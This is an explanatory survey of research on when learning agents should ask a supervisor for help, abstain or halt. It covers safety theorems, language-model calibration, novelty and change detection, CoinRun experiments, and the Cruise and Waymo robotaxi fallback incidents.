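Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can refute this model before the event. As long as the agent is pessimistic enough to consider it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The chance that it ever causes the event by itself, before anything else has, is at most

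(1 − *β*)/*v*,

where *v* is the probability the agent gave this model at the start. Nobody has to define the event or even think of it, which makes the result attractive for a vase that no flag mentions.

This protection requires extreme caution. If *v* is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a *β* of 0.99999999. An agent that pessimistic would also treat using a blue mug as a possible disaster until the supervisor had used one. The protection also ends once the event has happened, so if the supervisor ever breaks a vase, the theorem no longer limits the risk that the agent will break another. The theorems give no estimate of how long the agent takes to match the supervisor, and in general no computer could carry out the calculation.

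Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built a small working version. Their agent earned a reward of 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly, 0 for a wrong answer, and 0.25 for an eleventh action equivalent to asking for help. Nobody told it that this action was safe. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. To compute their most cautious policy, they repeatedly drew 20 of these networks and adjusted the policy to do better under the most pessimistic one. All the networks predicted a reward of 0.25 for the eleventh action, but their predictions for the other ten differed when the picture was unfamiliar.

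This policy asked for help on 89% of pictures of clothing, 68% of pictures of letters and 2% of new digits. A policy based on a single network asked on about 2% of the clothing. The letters on which the cautious policy failed to ask mostly looked like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. When the method had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures together, that policy asked only 29% of the time. So disagreement between networks can lead an agent to ask about things that look new, but the agent may still fail to ask about an object that resembles a familiar one.

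### Multiplying the chances of safety

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that doesn't require beliefs about every possible world. They define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. An agent with a 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 rounds has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

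Learning theorists usually measure *regret*, here the supervisor's result minus the agent's, and require only that its average per round approach zero. That would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became rarer. Plaut and colleagues require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

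To learn anything about situations in which it hasn't asked, the agent needs a link between similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call theirs *local generalisation*. Let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the supervisor's action there. For some constant *K* and any two situations *x* and *x*′,

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *K* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

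Copying what the supervisor did in a similar situation adds little risk. Suppose she showed the robot how to reach past a vase, and the vase is now 3 centimetres further left. If *K* is 0.001 per centimetre, repeating her movement adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its supervisor shrinks toward zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, catastrophe is almost certain even though the supervisor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the supervisor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

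For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with *K* = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The solution is to assume that the supervisor follows a reasonably simple rule. The agent must know a set of candidate policies that contains hers, and the set must be simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are tolerable. The set is simple enough if the best learner would make only a limited number of mistakes even when an adversary chose the situations. A looser limit on complexity is enough if situations arise with some randomness, so that nobody can choose them precisely to exploit the agent's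 weak points. Rules with one cut-off, such as "go round the vase if it is closer than so many centimetres", meet this looser limit.

Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. In a small share of rounds, also chosen at random, it asks the supervisor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with her.
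3. In the remaining rounds, it looks for the most similar stored situation in which the supervisor chose the action that the selected policy now proposes.
4. If that situation is too far away, it asks and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the regret from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both approach zero as *T* grows. The agent doesn't need to know *K*, and the candidate set can be infinite. Unlike the learner that asks whenever its remaining rules disagree, this one can make mistakes.

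### Environments with no way back

In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently close off some states. The paper's example is a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't ask for help can't tell which is which, and it gets only one try.

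The agent and the supervisor start in the same state and act separately, and then their total rewards are compared. Some earlier work judged an agent only by how well it acted in the states it reached, so an agent that had gone through the bad door looked perfect, because nothing it did there mattered. The new comparison counts the reward the agent loses in every later round.

The proof shows that the shortfall in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the regret from the catastrophe problem. Because that regret approaches zero as *T* grows, the average shortfall per round does too. The researchers believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where errors may be permanent.

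"Self-sufficient" may take a very long time, however. If a situation is described by *n* numbers, the bound on questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives the following shares of a million rounds:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

The bound on total catastrophe regret shrinks at the same slow rate, so it guarantees almost nothing for a robot that summarises each camera image in 100 numbers. These are worst-case limits, and a real robot might do much better. The paper suggests starting with existing recordings, so that the agent doesn't have to ask about every region of the space.

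### Which assumptions a user could check

The owner of a coffee robot could test some of these assumptions before relying on the theorems. The easiest to test is that the supervisor is safe, which matters because all the guarantees about the agent are relative to her. The owner could show her plans with known outcomes and count how many harmful ones she approves. If she approved none of 600 harmful plans, the rule of three would put her miss rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

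Engineers could partly test local generalisation by taking pairs of similar scenes in a simulator, copying the supervisor's action from one to the other, and measuring how much the risk rises. This would reveal common failures but could miss a sharp boundary, such as when a vase stands one centimetre closer to the edge and a light touch knocks it off. Plaut and colleagues answer that a good description of the scene would place two such scenes far apart. The agent needs only the correct distances between situations, not the description. But they acknowledge that having these distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

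Engineers can also hold back some of the supervisor's answers and check whether any candidate policy predicts them. A failure would show that the candidate set is too small, but a success wouldn't prove that the set contains her policy. Tests of Cohen and Hutter's assumption that the true world is among the agent's models have the same limit. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state, which a kitchen robot doesn't, because a camera can't tell fresh milk from sour.

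### Can a language model supply *p*?

A robot that plans with a language model could take *p* directly from the model's answer probabilities. This would work if the model were *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90% are right. The robot could then go ahead whenever the model assigned a probability of at least 99.5% to the answer that the plan is harmless.

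Models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Post-training, which turns these models into assistants through example conversations and human ratings, worsens calibration even when it improves accuracy. Most tests also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, a wrong guess is penalized no more than asking for help, so a model scores highest by always guessing.

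Other recent work mostly agrees. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the original Llama 2 model was well calibrated for each separate wording of a question, but saw signs that post-training harms this calibration. If so, *p* could depend on how the robot phrases its question. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested mathematics problems and found that even models without further training were badly overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was above 0.3 for every model, more than 60 times the coffee robot's threshold. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the models even more overconfident.

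The probabilities can still help identify which answers to doubt. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of questions. Most were overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated, but they were better at giving their right answers higher probabilities than their wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right one the higher probability about 86% of the time, while the weakest model did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

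They illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that always gives 0.9 to its right answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. A robot that took these numbers literally would see a risk of at least 10% everywhere and ask about every plan. With a cut-off of 0.85, it would ask about exactly the plans the model got wrong. In their experiment, 20 labelled questions were enough to choose a cut-off that clearly improved the models' scores when they lost one or two points for a wrong answer and none for declining. With those penalties, a model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50% or 67%, respectively, which is far below 99.5%.

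Several methods are meant to correct the model's probabilities. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature scaling as widely used. This method divides the model's raw scores by a number fitted to labelled examples, then converts them to probabilities. With two options and a divisor of 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%. This can correct general overconfidence, but with two options it doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. Robots could also ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that, after post-training, these statements are better calibrated than the answer probabilities.

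*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests correcting the training instead, by penalizing the model by the distance between its confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty would teach the model to claim certainty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a confidence of 100% has an average penalty of only 0.30. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the average penalty is then lowest at 70%. Both penalties can be computed only if somebody knows the right answers.

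Even a well-calibrated model may estimate the wrong probability. The probability that "take the short route" is the right next step differs from the probability that the short route breaks something the owner values. The robot has to prompt the model for the probability of harm, then check its estimates against labelled plans from kitchens like its owner's. Twenty such plans may be enough to choose a rough cut-off, but even if all 20 were harmless, they would only show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 14%.

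## Detecting that the environment has changed too much

Every estimate of risk comes from past situations, so the robot also needs a novelty score to detect when its current situation no longer resembles them.

### Computing a novelty score

The simplest novelty score measures how far a new observation is from the average one. Suppose the cups in the recordings, on average, weigh 400 grams and stand 30 centimetres from the counter's edge, with standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 20 grams and 5 centimetres. A 430-gram cup standing 40 centimetres from the edge is 1.5 standard deviations from the average in weight and 2 in position. If the two measurements are unrelated, its score is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25.

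Related measurements need more care. Heavier cups are usually fuller, so a heavy cup with little in it is stranger than either measurement suggests. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give its formula, which apart from a small term for numerical stability is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here *x* is the list of measurements, *μ* is the average list, and *Σ* is a table of how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. If weight and fullness have a correlation of 0.9, a cup that is one standard deviation above average in both scores about 1, while a cup that is one standard deviation above average in weight but one below in fullness scores 20.

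Engineers set the cut-off using the scores of ordinary observations that they held back when fitting the average. If they have 1,000 such scores and choose the 95th percentile, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score, and about 5% of ordinary observations will exceed it. Engineers don't need examples of dangerous scenes to do this, but they also can't tell from the percentile how many dangerous scenes will exceed the cut-off.

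Checking how far each observation is from the average misses any change that leaves each observation plausible. If the camera feed starts to lag by a second, every picture still shows an ordinary kitchen, but the robot may reach for where a cup was a second ago.

Another score measures how much the predictions of several models disagree, the signal that led Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agent to ask about unfamiliar pictures. Engineers train several networks to predict the result of an action, each on a different random sample of the recordings. Suppose five networks predict how much coffee the machine will pour in five seconds. For the usual machine they predict 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 millilitres, a variance of 0.4. For an unfamiliar machine they predict 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, a variance of 450. But if the usual machine's pump wears out and delivers only 10 millilitres, the networks still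 all predict about 50, so the score stays low.

The robot would detect the worn pump if it compared the prediction with what happened. But this prediction error can also fail to reveal a change, because an unfamiliar scene can be easy to predict. For example, a vase on the counter stays where it is from one moment to the next, so the prediction error stays low until the robot hits it.

In a larger test, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. A third of the way through each run, they introduced a fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck motor. They then compared each score with the score at the same moment in a twin run without the fault:

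| Score | Chance that a faulty step outscores a normal one | Normal steps flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of faulty ones | Steps until the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 82.7% | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Disagreement among models | 86.4% | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error of one network | 91.1% | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Best of the 15 detectors | 95.8% | 12.8% | 11.1 |

The best detector used one network to predict each step forwards and another to predict it backwards, but a version without the backward network did about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. Even the best detector flagged about one normal step in eight when its cut-off was low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

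The twin runs matter because many scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. In the earlier benchmark, one detector ranked a faulty step above a normal step from the same run 90% of the time, but above a step from a twin run only 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Detection results that don't control for this may partly reflect how long the agent has been running.

### Comparing how often scenes come up

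Taylor's rule rejects scenes that are far more probable in use than they were in training. Suppose the classifier's average loss per training scene is at most 1. It could still make serious mistakes in rare scenes. If vases appear in 0.1% of training scenes, a mistake about them could add a loss of 1,000 each time and still raise the average by only 1. In a house where 10% of scenes contain a vase, the average loss would be 100.

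The robot therefore relies on its classifier in scene *x* with probability

min(1, *d* × *p*_train(*x*)/*p*_use(*x*)),

and asks a person the rest of the time. The number *d* is the highest average cost from the classifier's mistakes that the robot's owner will accept. With *d* = 1, the robot relies on the classifier in 0.001/0.1 = 1% of vase scenes and asks in the other 99%. The worst possible average cost is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000, which is 1 again. Scenes without a vase are less common than in training, so the robot never asks about those.

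The rule depends only on how often scenes occur, so it misses a change in the right answer, such as the owner's switch to decaf. It also needs good estimates of both probabilities, which are hard to get for camera images. Irrelevant details can also cause unnecessary questions. If each recording includes the date, every new scene has a date that never appeared in training, and the robot will ask about nearly everything.

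### False alarms over a whole run

A cut-off that only 1% of ordinary steps exceed may sound strict, but a robot checks its score at every step. In a run of 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

For no more than 5% of ordinary 500-step runs to contain a false alarm, the false-alarm rate per step can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/500), or about 0.01%. The 95th-percentile cut-off that Mittag and colleagues used would produce about 25 false alarms in each run.

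Real steps aren't independent. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so false alarms cluster, and fewer runs contain one than the formula predicts. Engineers can avoid assuming independence by recording the highest score in each of 100 ordinary runs and setting the cut-off at the 95th percentile of those scores. This takes 100 complete runs, but setting a cut-off for single steps also takes a lot of data, because only one ordinary step in 10,000 should exceed it.

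A stricter cut-off also misses more real changes. Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve and a change raises them by two standard deviations. The robot detects the change on 37% of steps if the cut-off gives a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, but on only 4% if the rate is 0.01%.

### Adding up evidence

Many slightly raised scores in a row can be stronger evidence than one high score. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total:

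*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *ν* − *k*).

Here *e*ₜ is the novelty score at step *t*, *ν* is its ordinary average, and *k* is an allowance for normal variation. The robot raises an alarm when *g* reaches a limit. Suppose *ν* is 1, *k* is 0.5 and the limit is 10. A single score of 4 adds 2.5 to *g*, and five ordinary steps bring it back to zero. But if the score rises to 2 and stays there, each step adds 0.5 and the alarm comes after 20 steps. A robot that only checked whether a single score exceeded 4 would not detect this change.

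Single-step cut-offs miss slow drift for the same reason. Suppose the coffee machine wears out gradually and the score rises from 1 by 0.01 per step. The score takes 300 steps to reach 4, whereas the running total passes 10 after about 95. CUSUM also misses some drift, since a score that drifts up to 1.4 and stays there never exceeds the allowance. Engineers who regularly reset the ordinary average to match recent data could hide a much larger drift.

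Adding up evidence makes sense only if trouble lasts for more than a step or two. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) found such lasting trouble in a simulated maze, where an agent's prediction error stayed above its cut-off for long stretches. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) judged robot attempts by a learned measure of progress. Under visual changes such as blur and altered colours, a randomly chosen failure scored worse than a randomly chosen success at least 94% of the time when the measure covered the whole attempt. Single checks during an attempt were less reliable, but a verdict on the whole attempt may come too late to save the vase.

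The choice of which values to add up also matters. When Mittag and colleagues applied CUSUM directly to the agent's sensor readings, it raised an alarm after 182.5 steps on average and ranked faulty steps above normal ones only 74% of the time. These readings vary a lot during normal movement, which probably hid the faults. Averaging the best detector's scores over 20 steps worked much better. For faults of medium severity, averaging raised the ranking figure from 92.9% to 96.9% but delayed the alarm by four steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 20 centimetres during that delay.

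### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could detect that its goal had become ambiguous. They used the game CoinRun. When the coin is always at the far right during training, the agent learns to run to the end of the level and ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

The researchers trained a weak agent on the original levels and an expert, standing in for a human supervisor, on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 of the changed levels with each method of asking. Whenever it asked, the expert chose its action for that one step. A level earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking, so the agent couldn't score higher with one method just by asking more.

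Five of the methods used the agent's own doubt about what to do. Its network gives every possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The agent asked when one of the following passed a cut-off:

- the highest probability was low
- the highest logit was low
- the probability of the chosen action was low
- the logit of the chosen action was low
- the probabilities were spread evenly across the actions (high entropy)

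The cut-offs were percentiles from the original levels. With a cut-off at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent would ask on the 20% of training steps where it was least confident. In the changed levels, it also asked on about 20% of steps, and other percentiles matched just as closely. Moving the coin apparently did not make the agent less confident overall.

All five methods still beat playing without help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin.

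The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations to points close to a centre, then scores the novelty of a new observation by its distance from that centre. They applied it to the game images and, separately, to the weak agent's internal features, which are the numbers in the layer of its network just before the output. Deep-SVDD did clearly better than the five action-based methods when it used internal features, but only slightly better when it used images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

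An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat all five action-based methods and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin. Deep-SVDD with internal features also asked throughout the level, but its requests seemed unrelated to the coin.

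### Why the agent's internal state missed the coin

To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two policies on the changed levels themselves, which a real agent couldn't do in advance. At each step, these policies chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One received the game image, and the other received the weak agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone, but they asked at different times:

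| Input to the policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image had learned to ask about the coin. The other policy asked less often when there was a coin, and tended to ask near ledges. Coins were often on ledges, so the expert led the agent to many of them by helping it jump there.

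Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. A network could earn full reward in training by representing only the wall. The conclusion fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that their agent's reward predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. If the features don't represent the coin, neither a novelty score computed from them nor the agent's action probabilities can respond to it. A coffee robot that has learned to represent only cups and machines may likewise be as confident beside a vase as on an empty counter.

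### Time spent on the task

A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues changed one rule, so that the supervisor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports that the two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when its highest action probability was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which was the random method from 2024. Deep-SVDD and disagreement among models did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

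Because the agent now needed to ask only once, asking with a fixed probability at each step worked as a measure of time. An agent that asks with a 1% probability per step has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 95% chance by step 300. It is therefore less likely to get help on levels it can finish quickly, and nearly always gets help on levels where it is stuck. Time spent on a level was a better sign of trouble than the more sophisticated novelty scores. The permanent handover may also explain why low action probabilities did better than in 2024, since a supervisor who takes over at the wall can go back for the coin.

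Plaut points out that the time rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, asking after a long delay would usually be too late. A coffee robot that has spent ten minutes on a two-minute task should certainly ask, but the time rule would miss a robot that breaks the vase after nine seconds and finishes early.

Similar results appear outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more elaborate methods in several. Signals based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep-SVDD in ten environments.

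The researchers also looked for the cause of the weak results. The methods had to choose their cut-offs without access to the test conditions, but giving them full access made little difference in most environments. Replacing the whole method with a policy trained on the test conditions led to large improvements in ten environments. So the main problem was what the methods could express rather than their choice of cut-off. Among the policies trained on the test conditions, those that received the raw observation beat those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 environments.

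### Calling a language model

Some recent systems ask a language model for help instead of a person. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) tests this in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. At each step, the system runs the agent's network 100 times, switching off a random 20% of its units each time. It then measures how much the 100 answers differ and how uncertain they are on average, and adds the two measures. If the total passes a cut-off, a language model receives a description of the nearby squares and the agent's proposed move, and can replace that move.

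On new 8 × 8 maps, the size used in training, using a language model didn't help. The agent reached the goal in 79% of runs by itself and in 71 to 79% with a language model, depending on the model. On smaller maps, the agent alone almost always failed. With either of the two largest language models, which had 32 and 72 billion parameters, it succeeded in 95% of runs on 4 × 4 maps. On 7 × 7 maps, it succeeded in 58% and 68% of runs, respectively.

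The uncertainty score passed the cut-off on every step on the new map sizes, so a system that always consulted the language model would have made the same moves there. On familiar 7 × 7 maps, the system consulted the largest model on 58% of steps, and the model almost never changed the move. The experiment therefore shows that a large enough language model can help an agent on unfamiliar maps, but it offers little evidence that the score identifies the steps where the agent needs help.

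In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), the agent waits for a complete plan from a language model whenever its uncertainty passes 0.1. The researchers set this cut-off just above the agent's average uncertainty on a separate set of maps, which was about 0.09. A program simulates the plan to check that it avoids the holes and reaches the goal, and the agent then follows it. Such a low cut-off probably causes many false alarms, but waiting does little harm in this game.

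This system reached the goal in every run on 8 × 8 maps, compared with 79% of runs for the agent alone and 74% for the earlier system using the same small language model. When slippery ice sometimes sent moves astray, it succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 64% for the agent alone and 63% for the earlier system.

Detection explains only part of the agent's success. The language model starts planning when each run begins, and the agent switches to a checked plan as soon as one is ready, even if its uncertainty is low. The check also relies on a hand-written simulator that treats holes as forbidden. A similar check in a kitchen would reject a plan to push through the vase only if someone had already specified that vases mustn't break.

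### Changes in appearance and changes that matter

Novelty scores measure how different a situation is, and the robot needs to know whether the difference affects what it should do. The two often come apart:

| Change in the kitchen | Difference in the camera image | Effect on what the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| New wallpaper | Large | None |
| A vase on the counter | Small | Large |
| Milk that has gone sour | None | Large |

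A distance computed over the whole image would rank these in almost the wrong order. Any cut-off low enough to detect the vase would also make the robot ask about the wallpaper, and no cut-off would detect the milk. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple confidence signals are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves, and that more complex novelty detection may be worthwhile when the change is in how things look. The moved coin fits neither case well, because it barely changed the image and didn't lower the agent's confidence.

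A 2018 collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian shows the same problem. Plaut cites the official investigation of the collision, which happened partly because the car could not identify somebody crossing away from a crosswalk. Streets and pedestrians are both familiar to such a car, so it had to recognise that an unusual combination of them mattered.

A general vision model could narrow the gap by turning the image into a list of objects. The list would leave out the wallpaper and include the vase as a new item. It would also include a new fruit bowl or newspaper, so the robot would still have to ask which of these objects its owner minds it knocking over. That may be acceptable if a question bothers the owner far less than a broken vase would.

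## Stopping and what it achieves

A robot that asks about a vase needs somebody to answer. If its owner is asleep, it has to carry on or stop. Stopping has consequences too, because the kitchen keeps changing while the robot waits. If the arm freezes while tilting the pot, coffee keeps pouring onto the counter. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility and real-time coupling among five constraints that make physical tasks less forgiving than work on a computer.

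### The cost of each option

The rule that the robot should ask when *p* exceeds *c*/*L* took a prompt answer for granted. To compare all three options, let *h* be the loss from giving up a harmless plan, *F* the expected harm done by the fallback, and *q* the share of harmful plans that the supervisor wrongly approves. The expected losses are:

- proceed: *pL*
- ask: *c* + *pqL*
- halt: (1 − *p*)*h* + *F*

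The cost *c* now includes any harm that happens while the robot waits for an answer. As before, suppose a question costs 1, a broken vase 200 and a lost cup of coffee 10. The best choice then depends on the help available and on the fallback:

| Situation | Proceed if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Halt if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reliable help | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 90% | above 90% |
| Supervisor misses half of harmful plans | below 1% | 1% to 8.2% | above 8.2% |
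| No help, safe fallback | below 4.8% | never | above 4.8% |
| No help, fallback with an expected harm of 20 | below 14.3% | never | above 14.3% |

Without help, halting is better than proceeding when 200*p* exceeds 10(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 10/210, or 4.8%. The same threshold applies if help is so slow that waiting raises the expected loss from asking above about 9.5, because either proceeding or halting then has a lower expected loss at every value of *p*.

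Without the supervisor, the robot also takes some risks it would otherwise have asked about. At *p* = 3%, the expected loss is 6 for proceeding and 9.7 for halting, so the robot reaches past the vase.

The last row of the table describes a robot that has a 10% chance of dropping the pot on the vase if it stops mid-movement. With that much risk, stopping is worthwhile only when the plan itself is quite dangerous. Asking would also be riskier, since the robot has to hold the pot while it waits for a reply.

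### Abstaining without a supervisor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, work out what an agent can achieve by stopping when it has nobody to ask. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round, it sees a new situation and either follows the policy or abstains. Following the policy earns a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be any size. The agent sees the result only if it follows the policy, so it learns nothing when it abstains.

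The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Abstaining is always safe and earns exactly 0.
- The policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation.
- Similar situations give similar rewards, which differ by at most *K* per unit of distance between them.
- Situations arise independently from one fixed distribution.

The agent is given the number of rounds, *T*, in advance. It sets up a trusted region with a radius of ln *T* around the most familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and tries the policy in each. It permanently stops trying the policy in a cell once the results show that the average reward there is negative, after allowing for chance and for variation within the cell.

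For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8. If *K* is 1, a single mistake inside the region loses the agent at most about 14, which it may be able to make up over a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average shortfall per round, compared with always choosing the better option, approaches zero as *T* grows.

Some caution is provably necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that tries its policy in the first round regardless of what it sees can have an infinite expected loss. But caution fails if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose all of them are at distance *T*, and the policy either earns 1 in each or loses about *KT*. The agent has no safe way to find out which case it is in. If it never acts, it may give up a total of *T*, but if it acts even once, it may lose about *KT*.

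The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Leaving out constants, the limit on the total shortfall inside the trusted region is

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1),

where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With a single measurement and a million rounds, this comes to about 1.9 per round, although an agent that never did anything would fall short by at most 1 per round. The limit drops below 1 only after about 25 million rounds, and with more measurements it takes far longer. The agent may do much better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

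Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in this model, enough further rounds can make up for any loss. But a robot that breaks an heirloom vase cannot make up for it by making more coffee. The assumption that abstaining is always safe is also doubtful. Driverless cars are a good test of it because they often stop when something goes wrong.

### A fallback that injured someone

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi braked late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

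The car's fallback was to pull over. Engineers call the state it was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, so other options may be safer.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on features of the collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. It misclassified this collision as a side impact. The software therefore had to interpret an unusual event correctly to choose the right fallback, but a fallback is most useful when the software doesn't correctly interpret what happened.

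The car also had no time to get help. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move, since it had recently tracked a pedestrian who then disappeared. Waiting a few seconds in the lane would have done very little harm compared with what moving could do. The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. It still had not recognised that anyone was underneath.

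Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its recall covered 950 copies of the software. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, together they would reach 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. So a flaw too rare to show up in one car's lifetime can still injure somebody within a few years across a fleet. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary in this collision.

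### When every car asks at once

Staying put can do harm too. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge of these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting at intersections for an answer.

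In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops resulted from congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

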